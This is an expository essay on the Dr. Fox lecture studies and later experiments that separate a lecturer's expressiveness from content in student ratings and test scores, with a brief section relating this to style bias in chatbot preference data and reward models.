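# How far ratings measure delivery rather than substance: the Dr. Fox lectures, thin slices and AI preference data

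## What a rating measures, and how delivery can be separated from substance

Student ratings are the scores that students give a teacher or a course on a questionnaire. Universities use them to advise teachers, to help students choose courses and, in many places, to decide who gets tenure or promotion. Companies that build chatbots collect something similar when they ask people which of two answers they prefer. In both cases, the question is how much of the score reflects the content and how much reflects its presentation.

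Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, showed two groups of students at Southern Illinois University different videotaped lectures on the biochemistry of memory, both given by the same Hollywood actor. In one lecture he covered 26 teaching points in a flat manner. In the other he was enthusiastic, funny and friendly, but covered only four. Each group then filled in a rating form and took a 26-question multiple-choice test. The lively lecture received an average rating of 53.9 and the flat one 48.7, a difference small enough to be chance. Both groups scored 9.5 on the test.

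So the lively lecture won at least as much approval, and by this test neither lecture taught more. Students who heard the lively lecture, with its four teaching points, could have learned at most four answers from the tape, so more than half of their score of 9.5 must have come from guessing or prior knowledge. Students who heard the flat lecture heard the answers to all 26 questions and scored no better, so they seem to have missed most of the content.

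### Delivery, substance and the criterion

Delivery is how somebody presents something, as distinct from what they say. For a speaker it covers voice, gesture, warmth, confidence and fluency, and in a written answer it covers tone, length and formatting. Substance is the correct and relevant content that a lecture or an answer conveys, and what the audience gains from it. An audience can gain little even when there is plenty of content, as happened with the flat lecture.

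Ware and Williams varied one part of delivery, expressiveness, which includes enthusiasm, humour, friendliness and animation. They called it "seduction", a loaded word they took from a 1973 study in which the same actor, under the name "Dr. Fox", gave an entertaining but deliberately nonsensical lecture and won favourable ratings. The Dr. Fox effect is the strong influence of a speaker's expressiveness on ratings, which can hide differences in content.

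A rating is less simple than its single number suggests. The form that Ware and Williams used had 18 items, some about the lecturer's behaviour and some about results such as increased knowledge or broadened interest. The educational psychologist Herbert Marsh built a questionnaire that separates nine aspects of teaching, among them organisation, breadth of coverage and enthusiasm. One of its items asks whether the teacher used humour to improve the presentation. If a lecturer becomes funnier, the score on that item ought to rise, and nobody should call the rise an error. Trouble starts when somebody adds all the items together and reads the total as a measure of how much students learned. (Researchers still disagree about when an influence on ratings counts as a bias.)

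To check a rating, a researcher needs a criterion, which is another measure to compare it with. The most widely accepted criterion for teaching is how much students learn. In *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching*, Marsh (1984) also reviews teachers' ratings of themselves, the opinions of colleagues who sit in on classes, and counts of specific behaviours by trained observers. Marsh argues that no single criterion settles whether ratings are valid. In a study he did with J. U. Overall, the criteria did not correlate significantly with one another, even though each correlated with student ratings.

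Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. When three colleagues visited each teacher's classes at a newly opened university, their ratings of the same teacher correlated at only .26 on average. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so one visitor's ratings account for about 7% of the variance in another's. The visitors' ratings also correlated at just .20 with students' ratings, but this is weak evidence against the students' ratings because the visitors agreed so little with one another.

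### Varying one thing at a time

Another weakness of correlations from real classrooms, Ware and Williams complained, is that they do not show which variables are the "chickens" and which the "eggs". If popular lecturers' students also do better in examinations, good teaching may cause both the approval and the marks, or keen students may give high ratings and learn more whoever teaches them.

An experiment can separate delivery from substance by keeping the words fixed and varying how they are spoken. Before the Dr. Fox work began, Coats and Smidchens had lecturers deliver the same script word for word with more or less gesture, vocal inflection and animation. Audiences learned more from the dynamic versions, but the study collected no ratings, so it cannot show whether ratings tracked learning. The 1973 Dr. Fox study collected ratings but gave no test.

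The complementary experiment keeps the delivery fixed and varies the content. Carpenter and Haddan, two earlier writers on teaching, had seen students applaud a confident speaker who offered vague generalities on a topic he did not know, and suggested that researchers manipulate both information and emotional delivery. Ware and Williams did this with a two-way design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of the other. They made a lively and a flat version of each of three scripts, with 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and used random numbers to assign 207 students to the six tapes.

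| Lecture | Mean rating | Mean test score (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Lively, 26 points | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively, 4 points | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat, 26 points | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat, 4 points | 34.4 | 8.4 |

A factor's main effect is the average difference it makes across the levels of the other factor. The two lively lectures have an average rating of about 56 and the two flat ones about 41.6, so expressiveness has a main effect of about 14 points in this part of the data. The main effect of content is about 9 points.

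An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. Cutting the content from 26 points to four lowered the flat lecturer's rating by 14.3 points and the lively lecturer's by only 4.1. This pattern worries people because it suggests that a charming speaker can drop most of the material with little effect on their ratings. Across all six tapes, the interaction was statistically significant for ratings, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large, but it was not significant for test scores. Cutting the lively lecturer's content lowered students' test scores by three questions on average, even though it barely lowered their ratings.

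That last comparison is possible only because Ware and Williams measured approval and learning separately. By ratings alone, the lively lecture that covered 26 points looks nearly the same as the one that covered four.

In an experiment, a factor's share of the variance depends on how far the experimenter varied it. Judging by the test statistics that Ware and Williams published, expressiveness accounted for roughly 9% of the variance in test scores and content for roughly 5%, with most of the remainder coming from differences among students who had watched the same tape. These figures don't show that delivery generally matters twice as much as content. If the low-content lecture had covered 20 points instead of four, content's share would presumably have been smaller. Marsh makes the same point when he asks whether the manipulations in such experiments match the differences between real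 teachers.

Delivery and substance are also never perfectly separated. To keep the tapes about equally long, Ware and Williams padded the lectures that had less content with unrelated stories, circular discussion and promises of what the lecture would cover. Marsh suspects that this padding also made those lectures less clear, in which case varying the content also varied the clarity.

### Three claims that need different evidence

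Discussions of the Dr. Fox effect tend to conflate three claims. The weakest is that delivery raises ratings. A stronger one is that delivery raises ratings without raising learning. The strongest, called educational seduction, is that an expressive speaker makes people believe they have learned when they have not. Ratings alone can support only the weakest claim. Supporting the second also requires a test of what people learned. Supporting the third requires ratings, a test and a judgment of learning, which is the learner's own estimate of how much they have learned or will remember.

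Delivery can raise both ratings and learning. In three controlled experiments on online teaching, with six samples and 1,465 participants, Tikochinski, Babad and Hammer (2025), in *Teacher's nonverbal expressiveness boosts students' attitudes and achievements*, found that an expressive teacher received better evaluations and produced better test results. Results under the unexpressive teacher varied widely between samples, apparently with participants' motivation. Either an incentive for good performance or a high-prestige introduction for the teacher raised scores to the level reached with the expressive teacher. These findings hint that expressiveness improves learning partly by giving people a reason to pay attention. If so, it should help less when people already have one.

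Other experiments found that smoother delivery raised ratings without improving learning. In *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues kept the script and slides of a 22-minute lecture identical and changed only the voice, which was either smooth or full of stumbles and "ums". In their first experiment, students rated the smooth lecturer as much more effective, but test scores were 66% after the smooth lecture and 65% after the halting one.

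A null result like that is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference. Motz, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017) checked this in *A dissociation between engagement and learning* by including spaced repetition, a known aid to memory. Participants studied 36 pairs of Indonesian and English words after video instructions from an actor who was either enthusiastic or neutral. Half of each group saw the repetitions of a pair back to back, and half saw them spread out. A week later, spacing had improved recall, so the test could detect a real gain. Enthusiasm produced no reliable improvement, though participants with the enthusiastic instructor left fewer answers blank. The study was not quite a clean test of delivery, because the enthusiastic script also used warmer and more personal wording. Participants also earned 25 cents per correct word, which may have supplied the motivation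 that enthusiasm would otherwise have provided.

Expressive delivery may even hinder learning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Instructors' expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners' prior knowledge is low*, showed 227 sixth-graders at a rural Chinese school a short video on the classification of vertebrates. Pupils who saw a smiling, gesturing instructor reported more satisfaction but averaged 12.60 out of 18, against 16.04 for pupils who saw a stiff one. The gap is very large, but the team assigned whole classes to the videos, three to each, so differences between classes could explain part of it. In a second sample, urban pupils with more prior knowledge were also more satisfied with the expressive instructor, but learning did not differ between the two groups.

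These results bear on educational seduction only if the researchers also asked what learners believed they had learned. Carpenter and colleagues asked students to predict their scores just before the test, and both groups predicted an average of 62%, so in that experiment the smooth voice raised approval without creating an illusion of learning. Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, replayed the original nonsense lecture to new audiences and similarly found that students enjoyed it but did not think they had learned from it.

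Students can still badly misjudge how much they have learned. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* describes an experiment in introductory physics courses that randomly assigned students to active instruction or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with the same content and handouts. Students in the active group learned more but felt they had learned less. Because the experiment varied the whole method of teaching, it cannot isolate the effect of delivery, but it does show that students' feeling of having learned cannot replace a test.

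### The same question for written answers

For chatbots, the counterpart of the rating form is preference data, which records which of two or more AI answers a rater preferred. Developers and public leaderboards use these votes to rank models, and developers also use them in training. A developer commonly builds a reward model, which learns from the votes to predict which answers raters would prefer and scores new answers accordingly. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. An automated judge is a language model instructed to score or compare answers in place of a human rater. Style bias is a preference for an answer because of its form, even when its content is no better.

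The choice of criterion matters here as much as it did for lectures. A developer can check an answer against something outside the rater's opinion, such as whether a program runs or a date is right. But the natural way to check a reward model is to measure how often it predicts votes that the developer kept out of its training, and those votes come from the same sort of raters as the training votes. The model can therefore score well by reproducing whatever influenced the raters, including formatting.

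Marsh points out that people know from experience what a lively speaker sounds like, but four teaching points in a twenty-minute lecture may seem reasonable to someone with nothing to compare them with. Marsh therefore predicted that students who saw both a full and a thin lecture would judge the content more accurately. Chatbot raters who see two answers side by side have an advantage over students who see only one lecture, because they can make that comparison every time. It helps them notice that one answer covers more than the other, but it does not show which one is correct.

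## The Dr. Fox lecture of 1973 and its repetition in 2014

Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly staged the Dr. Fox lecture to find out how far a speaker's manner could win over an audience without help from the content. Their paper, *The Doctor Fox Lecture: A Paradigm of Educational Seduction*, appeared in the *Journal of Medical Education* in July 1973. The audience heard only one lecture, on a subject new to most of them, and had nothing to compare it with.

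Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, describes the 1973 study's hypothesis that, if a lecture is impressive enough, experienced students can "feel satisfied that they have learned" even though its content is irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless. That phrase combines satisfaction with a lecture and the belief that one learned from it, but the study measured only satisfaction. According to *Forførende entusiasme* ("Seductive enthusiasm"), Strømsø's 2016 Norwegian review of forty years of Dr. Fox research, no Dr. Fox study explicitly asked listeners whether they had learned anything until 2014.

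### The hoax

Michael Fox was an actor who had appeared in *Batman* and *Hogan's Heroes* and had often played doctors on television. He knew nothing about game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each side's best choice depends on what the others do. According to Improbable Research's *The Legendary Dr. Fox Lecture* (2011), he received a *Scientific American* article on the subject, and his training, only the day before the lecture. Improbable Research credits the actor with turning the article into nonsense, while Knight credits the researchers.

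The researchers coached him to make "excessive use of double talk, neologisms, non sequiturs, and contradictory statements" (1973 paper, quoted in Merritt's 2008 *Bias, the Brain, and Student Evaluations of Teaching*). Neologisms are invented words, and non sequiturs are conclusions that do not follow from what came before. The researchers also had him joke, gesture, show warmth towards his listeners and bring in unrelated topics. According to Knight, he also had a great voice, excellent visual aids and a smile that made the audience feel he cared.

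He played Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on the application of mathematics to human behaviour. Fox's impressive biography was entirely fictitious and, in Improbable Research's version, included a post at the Albert Einstein School of Medicine. His topic was "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Open Culture's *The Dr. Fox Lecture* (2011) places the first performance in 1970, at a conference near Lake Tahoe. According to Armstrong (1980), the talk lasted an hour and the discussion half an hour. Knight describes Fox's part in the discussion as no less contrived than the lecture.

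Fifty-five people saw the lecture, in three groups. Armstrong and Knight both write as if the actor had performed three times. Merritt, who cites the 1973 paper page by page, reports that only the first group saw him in person and the other two watched a videotape, and Strømsø's account agrees. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online forum discussion of the paper, lists 11 people at a teacher-training conference, 11 mental health educators, and 33 educators and administrators taking a graduate course in the philosophy of education. So only about eleven people had the chance to question Dr. Fox, and three-fifths of the sample came from a single university course.

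### The questionnaire and the answers

After the lecture, the listeners filled in a form with eight items. Seven were yes-or-no questions and the eighth invited written comments.

| Question | Majority answer |
|---|---|
| Did he dwell on the obvious? | No |
| Did he seem interested in the subject? | Yes |
| Did he give enough examples? | Yes |
| Was his material well organised? | Yes |
| Did he stimulate your thinking? | Yes (over 90%) |
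| Was his presentation interesting? | Yes |
| Have you read any of his publications? | No |

The last question was a trap, because Dr. Fox had no publications. Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, reports that nine listeners said they had read some. Retellings disagree on this number, and "nine" may be a slip for 9%, which in a group of eleven is one person. That would make the finding much less remarkable, since one listener could have been confused or boastful.

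Many of the written comments were warm. Merritt quotes listeners who praised an "excellent presentation", a "relaxed manner" and even a "good analysis of subject". The forum discussion includes more critical comments. One listener found the lecture "too intellectual", another said it lacked relevant examples, and a third complained that Dr. Fox kept leaving off the last few phrases that would have tied his ideas together. The participant who collected these comments took them as face-saving ways of admitting that the lecture had made no sense.

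That reading is plausible, and it complicates the most repeated claim about the study, made by both Armstrong and Knight, that nobody saw through the hoax. None of the seven questions was about whether the lecture made sense, so listeners could express doubts only by volunteering a comment. Armstrong also writes that the audience found the lecture "clear and stimulating". The answers support "stimulating", but the only support for "clear" comes from the questions about examples and organisation, and a listener could answer yes to both without having followed the argument.

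### Objections to the study

Naftulin and colleagues had no control group, yet they concluded that "style was more influential than content in providing learner satisfaction" (quoted by Open Culture). To show this, they would have had to vary both style and content, as Ware and Williams later did. In 1973 every listener got the same lively style and the same empty content. The study also had no baseline scores from ordinary speakers at such conferences. If those speakers received even more favourable answers than Dr. Fox, his listeners may have noticed that something was missing and marked him down for it.

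It is also unclear which part of the performance earned the approval. Merritt, a law professor, cites the study to support the view that ratings depend heavily on smiles, gestures and other nonverbal behaviour. Dr. Fox did smile and gesture, but he also told jokes, used academic-sounding jargon, was given a grand introduction and spoke about something his listeners could not check. Any of these might have raised his ratings.

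The introduction and the unfamiliar subject each cast doubt on what the ratings mean. People who hear that a speaker is a world authority may blame themselves when they cannot follow, and people who know nothing about game theory cannot spot bad game theory. One participant in the forum discussion argued that if a fake expert does not stand out among real ones, either the meeting or the whole field is a sham. Others replied that the listeners were experts in something else, and that people are bad at admitting they did not understand. The objection about expertise seems right, because the failure of psychiatrists and school administrators to catch a fake game theorist is weak evidence about the standards of their own fields.

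Most of the questions were about things Dr. Fox did well. He did seem interested, and he did present his material in an interesting way, so listeners who answered yes were correct. Critics also pointed to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Leaving aside the question about publications, yes was the favourable answer to five of the other six, so a listener who ticked yes every time would have looked like an admirer. The exception was the question about dwelling on the obvious, to which most people answered no. This suggests that habitual agreement does not explain everything, though it is weak evidence, since a speaker who makes up words is unlikely to dwell on the obvious.

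The most damaging objection is that the 1973 team did not test learning. Strømsø traces it to R. M. Kaplan, who raised it in 1974. Ware and Williams conceded the point the same year, although Ware was one of the three people who had run the hoax. They added that the team had not asked listeners how much they thought they had gained either, so nobody could know whether any illusion of learning had occurred. Yet the team had warned in its 1973 paper that students' satisfaction might be "little more than the illusion of having learned". The only questionnaire item close to learning is the one about stimulating people's thinking, which is a poor substitute because puzzlement or irritation can also make people think.

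Knight also considered the objections that the situation was artificial, that the audience rated only one lecture, and that they had no coming test to make them concentrate. Knight gave these little weight, because Ware and Williams had gone on to vary students' motivation and still found that ratings of a lively lecturer did not reflect how much the lecture covered. Strømsø gave more weight to the artificiality, because lecturers do not normally set out to deliver nonsense. The two were judging different things. The hoax can show that a lecture without content can be rated favourably, but not how often this happens in universities, which depends on how often lecturers are charming but lack substance.

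### A much-cited film that few had seen

People kept citing the study anyway. According to Strømsø, Google Scholar listed 463 citations by 2016, 125 of them from after 2010. Opponents of student ratings have used the study for decades as evidence that the ratings are worthless.

Kurtz describes a survey that asked 70 of these citing authors whether they had seen the film of the lecture. Of the 48 who replied, only five had. Kurtz credits the survey to Mikhail Simkin, who had estimated in earlier research that authors copy 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the cited work. The citing authors may still have read the Dr. Fox paper, and scholars can responsibly cite an experiment from its published report. The film was also hard to get until 2011, when Reto Schneider, who wrote *The Mad Science Book*, obtained the footage and posted it online.

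The film matters here because readers of the written report must trust the researchers that the content was empty and the performance seductive. The Israeli psychologist Elisha Babad had read the paper several times before he first cited it, but had not watched the lecture. He admitted this in a footnote and added that seeing the tape had changed his opinion of the research and prompted him to repeat the study.

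### The film shown again

Babad, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Eyal Peer, of Bar-Ilan University, used the original footage and questionnaire. They replaced the professionals of 1973 with university students because the dispute had always been about students' ratings. Strømsø counts seven groups of participants. Peer and Babad designed the differences between the groups to test the rival explanations that critics had offered for Dr. Fox's success.

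They addressed acquiescence in several ways. In some conditions they reworded positive questions as negative ones. A student who agrees with everything will then agree with criticism too, and the speaker's ratings should fall sharply. In other conditions they added a warning to the form that respondents tend to agree with any statement, and asked students to "respond according to your true feelings". They also replaced yes-or-no answers with six-point scales, because a student limited to yes or no may tick yes for a lecture that was merely tolerable.

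To test the effect of prestige, the researchers cut the introduction that presented Dr. Fox as a world authority. They also showed the film to a class of graduate students who had studied game theory, to test the effect of the audience's ignorance of the subject.

Students still rated Dr. Fox favourably in every sample. These biases may have raised the 1973 scores somewhat, but the favourable result did not depend on any one of them. The game theory class is perhaps the most instructive case. Students there who knew the subject told Peer and Babad that the content was meaningless, yet they still rated the speaker as engaged and entertaining. On the original questionnaire, they could record their view of the content only in the space for comments.

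Peer and Babad then asked students whether they had learned anything from the lecture, which the 1973 team had not asked. They used a variety of formats and conditions, and most students said they had not learned anything.

Accounts differ on how large that majority was. Kurtz writes that "almost all" of the students reported no learning, while Strømsø, who examined the results more closely, finds that about 30% felt they had learned something. Strømsø's figure deserves more trust because it comes from a peer-reviewed article that presents it as a qualification to Peer and Babad's conclusion. Their paper's title declares educational seduction "ruled out". That holds for the typical student, but the roughly 30% who felt they had learned something are a sizeable minority.

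### Enjoying a lecture and believing one learned from it

The original hypothesis joined liking a lecture with believing that one has learned from it, and the 2014 repetition separated the two. If they were the same thing, or if the first reliably produced the second, students who gave Dr. Fox high marks should also have reported learning from him. Most did not. Both answers were reasonable, since an audience can rate a comedian highly without thinking it has learned anything.

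The 2014 study reproduced the 1973 ratings, which supports the Dr. Fox effect, but it counts against educational seduction, the interpretation that had made those ratings notorious. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the 2014 study as the only repetition of the 1973 one and gives the outcome as "mixed". That label is based only on the abstract, but it fits the results.

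The support for the Dr. Fox effect is narrower than it looks, because Peer and Babad varied the questionnaire, the introduction and the audience but used the same film. Without a dull delivery of the same nonsensical lecture for comparison, their results cannot show how much of the approval came from Dr. Fox's expressiveness and how much from other sources, such as politeness or the novelty of forty-year-old footage.

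The same gap makes the 30% hard to interpret. The lecturer's lively manner may have convinced these students that they had learned. Strømsø suspects a general weakness of self-assessment, which an enthusiastic lecturer might make worse. This suspicion is based on an experiment by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which the weaker half of the participants in a logic test expected, both before and after taking it, to do better than average. If a flat reading of the same script had also left 30% of students believing that they had learned, the result would not be evidence of seduction.

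Some of the 30% may have been right. The script began as a real article, and a student who had never heard of game theory could have learned at least that the field exists. Whether that counts as learning "anything" depends on how broadly the student read the question.

The students in 2014 were asked directly whether they had learned, and the question may itself have made them more critical. The professionals in 1973 were not asked, so it is unknown whether they thought they had learned anything. Some of them may have gone home convinced that they understood game theory a little better. One participant in the forum discussion mentions that people remained earnestly interested in applying game theory to the education of doctors even after they learned that Dr. Fox was a fake. Being interested in a subject is different from approving of the speaker or believing that one has learned.

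The finding is useful to anyone who designs a rating form. Students who approve of a lecturer may rate what they learned much lower, and they will say so if asked. Kurtz reports that Peer and Babad wanted future research to focus more on how well students can judge their own learning and less on how they perceive their teachers' behaviour.

Dr. Fox's nonsense lecture cannot show how well students judge their own learning, because "I learned nothing" was close to the correct answer for everybody. Self-assessment is harder after a coherent lecture that leaves out most of its subject or gets some of it wrong.

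## Controlled experiments that varied content and expressiveness separately

Ware and Williams built their 1974 experiment around coherent lectures that left out most of their subject, a flaw that is harder to detect than nonsense. They filmed the Dr. Fox actor delivering three scripts, with 26, 14 and 4 teaching points, each in a lively and a flat version. This time nobody introduced him, so an impressive biography could not raise his ratings.

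The students came from three general studies classes at Southern Illinois University in the autumn of 1973. Ware and Williams randomly split each class in two and showed each half a different tape. Of the 280 students enrolled, 207 attended and gave complete answers. Since each class saw only two of the tapes, some comparisons between tapes are also comparisons between classes. Ware and Williams judged the groups equivalent on all seven characteristics they checked, including age, previous grades and how much students thought they already knew about the subject.

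The test had one question for each point in the fullest lecture. Figures in brackets below are standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores spread around the average.

| Lecture | Mean rating | Mean test score (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive, 26 points | 58.0 (13.9) | 12.5 (5.3) |
| Expressive, 14 points | 59.1 (15.2) | 10.9 (3.4) |
| Expressive, 4 points | 53.9 (13.7) | 9.5 (2.7) |
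| Flat, 26 points | 48.7 (15.2) | 9.5 (3.9) |
| Flat, 14 points | 35.5 (11.5) | 7.7 (2.6) |
| Flat, 4 points | 34.4 (11.5) | 8.4 (2.2) |

### What delivery and content each changed

Averaged over the three scripts, expressive delivery raised the mean rating from about 39.5 to 57.0 (about 1.3 standard deviations) and the mean test score from about 8.5 to 11.0 (about 0.7). Averaged over the two delivery styles, cutting the script from 26 content points to 4 lowered ratings by 9.2 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) and test scores by two questions (about 0.6).

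Delivery therefore did more than raise ratings, and Ware and Williams wrote that the Dr. Fox effect "appears to be much more than an illusion". But they could not tell whether the expressive lecturer had helped students learn the material or had only motivated them to try harder on the test.

Content affected ratings more when the lecturer was flat than when he was expressive, which the averages do not show. The flat lecturer's rating was 14.3 points lower with the thinnest script than with the fullest. Most of that drop, 13.2 points, came between the scripts with 26 and 14 teaching points, and students rated him about the same whether he covered 14 or four. The expressive lecturer's rating dropped only 4.1 points from the fullest script to the thinnest, and his lecture with 14 teaching points got the highest rating of the six. Ware and Williams concluded that ratings reflect content better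 when the lecturer is dull.

They also concluded that ratings of the expressive lecturer did not reflect content at all, because none of the differences among his three ratings was statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since with about 35 students per tape and such widely varying ratings, a measured drop of 4.1 points is compatible with a true drop of anything from zero to about ten. The significant interaction supports the weaker conclusion that thin content lowered the expressive lecturer's ratings less than the flat lecturer's.

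"Seduction" is also a strong word for these ratings. Spence (1976), *Effects of Teaching Style, Lecture Content and Student Academic Major upon Faculty Evaluations*, repeated the experiment at the University of Oklahoma with Ware's scripts, rating form and test, and described the materials in more detail. The rating was the sum of 18 items, each on a five-point scale. If each item was scored from 1 to 5, totals could range from 18 to 90, with a midpoint of 54. On that scale, the best-liked lecture in Illinois was only a little above the midpoint, and the expressive lecture with four teaching points was almost exactly on it. Students rated the expressive Dr. Fox as acceptable and the inexpressive one as poor.

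### Two lectures with the same test score

The expressive lecture with four teaching points and the flat lecture with 26 both produced an average test score of 9.5. Expressiveness may have made up for the 22 missing points, but the strength of this evidence depends on how students answered questions about material they had not learned.

Each question had four options, so somebody who knew nothing and guessed every time would average 6.5. A student who had learned *k* of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score, on average,

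*k* + (26 − *k*)/4 = 6.5 + 0.75*k*.

Solving for *k* gives a rough estimate of how many points the average student took away from each tape.

| Lecture | Points covered | Estimated points learned |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 8.0 |
| Expressive | 14 | 5.9 |
| Expressive | 4 | 4.0 |
| Flat | 26 | 4.0 |
| Flat | 14 | 1.6 |
| Flat | 4 | 2.5 |

By this estimate, both groups learned four points, out of four in the expressive lecture and 26 in the flat one.

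The formula assumes that students who did not know an answer guessed at random, which is probably not quite true. Some will have ruled out a silly option or remembered something from a biology class. Ware and Williams did not test a group who had seen no lecture, so we don't know what students would have scored without one. If they would have scored 8, a score of 9.5 would mean they had gained only 1.5 points from the lecture. The two groups would still be tied, since they were alike to begin with, but both lectures would have taught almost nothing.

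The tie is also imprecise. Given the spread of the scores, the true averages could differ by about a question and a half in either direction, equivalent to about two teaching points. Luck was clearly a large part of the scores at the bottom of the table. Pure guessing on a test like this produces a standard deviation of 2.2, the same as that of the students who saw the flat lecture with four points. Little can be concluded from their outscoring the students who heard ten more points in the same monotone.

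Comparisons with the full expressive lecture are more reliable. Students who watched it scored three questions higher than students who heard the same 26 points delivered flatly, and also three higher than students who saw an expressive lecture with only four points. Better delivery and fuller content therefore improved scores equally in this experiment, but better delivery raised ratings by 9.3 points and fuller content by only 4.1.

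### The repeat in Oklahoma

For the repeat, Spence recorded four new tapes with a different lecturer, leaving out the script with 14 points. The expressive version was friendly, with a well-modulated voice. In the poor version the lecturer was aloof, spoke in a monotone and had several distracting mannerisms. Four doctoral students rated the tapes on tone, mannerisms and apparent interest in students, and scored the good delivery about twice as high as the poor one, so the manipulation worked. Spence then assigned 62 introductory psychology students at random to the tapes. (The microfilm record dates the dissertation to 1976, although Spence cites work published after that.)

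| Lecture | Mean rating | Mean test score (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Good delivery, 26 points | 62.6 | 15.4 |
| Good delivery, 4 points | 57.3 | 9.2 |
| Poor delivery, 26 points | 40.1 | 11.6 |
| Poor delivery, 4 points | 49.2 | 8.8 |

The ratings again depended mostly on delivery, which accounted for about 25% of their variance. In Illinois the share was about 27%, calculated from the published averages. Students again rated the good speaker's full and thin lectures almost the same, although they learned far more from the full one.

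In Oklahoma, content accounted for 23% of the variance in test scores and delivery for under 4%, whereas in Illinois delivery had mattered more than content. Spence's students also rated the dull lecturer lower when he covered 26 points than when he covered four. Perhaps a twenty-minute lecture in a monotone is harder to sit through when it is dense with facts than when it is made up of rambling stories. Each of those two groups had only 14 students, so the reversal may be a fluke, but it makes it hard to accept the suggestion from Illinois that ratings of a dull lecturer are a good guide to how much he covers.

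Spence had also expected natural science students to care more about content and social science students to care more about manner, on the theory that people who choose the sciences respond less to social cues. The two groups did not differ reliably in ratings or test scores.

### Giving students a reason to learn

Results from people who watch a tape with nothing at stake may not generalise to students who sit exams. Williams and Ware addressed this objection in a 1976 study. As Knight describes the design, they kept the three levels of content and two levels of expressiveness, and added two levels of motivation by telling students about the test either before or after the lecture. Students told afterwards could still try harder on the test, while those told beforehand could also listen harder, so the comparison bears on whether expressiveness works through attention or through effort on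 the test.

The passage Knight quotes from Williams and Ware contains a misprint that reverses one of their results. In the reprinted version, they report "an appreciable difference in satisfaction ratings" according to content for highly expressive lectures, but they write in the next sentence that, as in their previous study, ratings of such lectures did not reflect content coverage or achievement. "An" should evidently be "no". In Spence's summary of the same study, ratings responded to content when the lecturer was flat but not when he was expressive, which confirms the correction.

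The 1976 study repeated the pattern in the ratings but not the one in the test scores. According to Spence, expressiveness had no effect on achievement in that study. In 1974, a defender of student ratings could say that students rated the expressive lecturer higher partly because they had learned more from him. That defence does not work for the 1976 study taken as a whole.

Another objection was that students might be charmed by one lecture with little content but see through the lecturer in the next. Williams and Ware tested this in 1977 by showing students a second lecture in the same style and with the same amount of content as the first. Spence reports that ratings still did not accurately reflect content or students' performance.

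This answers the objection only in part. Two taped lectures are much less than a term, in which students have a textbook, an exam and classmates to compare notes with. The design also didn't help students notice what was missing, because hearing two lectures with little content doesn't show them what a full one would sound like.

### Splitting the rating into its parts

All these analyses used a total score, which adds up answers about very different things and so can hide differences between them. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (1981), Marsh and Ware reanalysed two of the experiments using factor analysis, which finds groups of rating items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The 18 items formed five groups, or factors, including the instructor's enthusiasm, the instructor's knowledge, and organisation and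 clarity.

They then looked at each factor under three incentive conditions. In the condition they considered most like a classroom, students knew before the lecture that they would be tested and rewarded for correct answers. Here the Dr. Fox effect disappeared, and students distinguished expressiveness from content in their ratings. Expressiveness raised only the ratings of enthusiasm. Content coverage had no effect on those ratings, but it raised test scores and ratings of the instructor's knowledge and, according to Marsh, of organisation and clarity.

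Without an incentive, expressiveness had more effect than content on all five factors and on the test. The test result is odd, because it means students' scores depended more on how the lecturer spoke than on whether he had mentioned the answers. Marsh takes this as a sign that lively delivery matters most when nothing else keeps students listening.

Which condition deserves more weight depends on the audience. University students do face exams, but usually weeks later, and many sit through a given lecture without thinking about the exam. Conference audiences and people who watch lectures online for interest mostly face no test, so the condition without an incentive is the realistic one for them. Findings of no effect also call for caution, because splitting students by incentive leaves fewer in each condition, which makes a modest effect easier to miss.

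Ware and Williams had meanwhile tried another way to rescue the total score. At the end of their 1974 paper, they suggested that a weighted sum of the items might be more useful than a simple one. They tested this in *Discriminant Analysis and Classification of Teaching Effectiveness Using Student Ratings* (Ware and Williams, 1976). They used the answers of the original 207 students to find the weights that best separated groups who had seen different kinds of lecture, then tried the weights on 213 students in a psychology course. The weighted scores identified enthusiastic lecturers well but were no better than before at identifying lecturers who gave more information.

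This fits poorly with the claim that students' answers contain a usable signal about content. The incentive may explain the difference, since Marsh and Ware found that signal most clearly among students who expected a test and a reward. If so, ratings can reveal thin content only when students have been listening for content, and later analysis can't supply the missing information.

### Pooling the experiments

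Other teams made their own tapes, and in 1982 Abrami, Leventhal and Perry combined all the known Dr. Fox studies in a meta-analysis. According to Marsh's summary, expressiveness had a substantial effect on overall ratings and a small effect on achievement, while the reverse was true of content. The interaction between the two, which had made the 1974 experiment famous, was real but minor. No interaction accounted for more than 5% of the variance in ratings.

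Spence's experiment illustrates this crossover well. The 1974 experiment fits it less well, because delivery influenced even the test scores more than content did. An early, much-cited experiment can easily be unrepresentative, and here the pooled evidence deserves more trust on what raises test scores.

Effect sizes depended heavily on the tapes. Lectures recorded at the University of Manitoba produced effects on ratings and achievement twice as large as those of the Ware and Williams tapes. This is unsurprising, since what counts as "expressive" or "flat" depends on the performer and the recording. Ware and Williams used one actor throughout, so their 207 students provided a good estimate of how people respond to him but a much poorer one of how people respond to lively lecturers in general.

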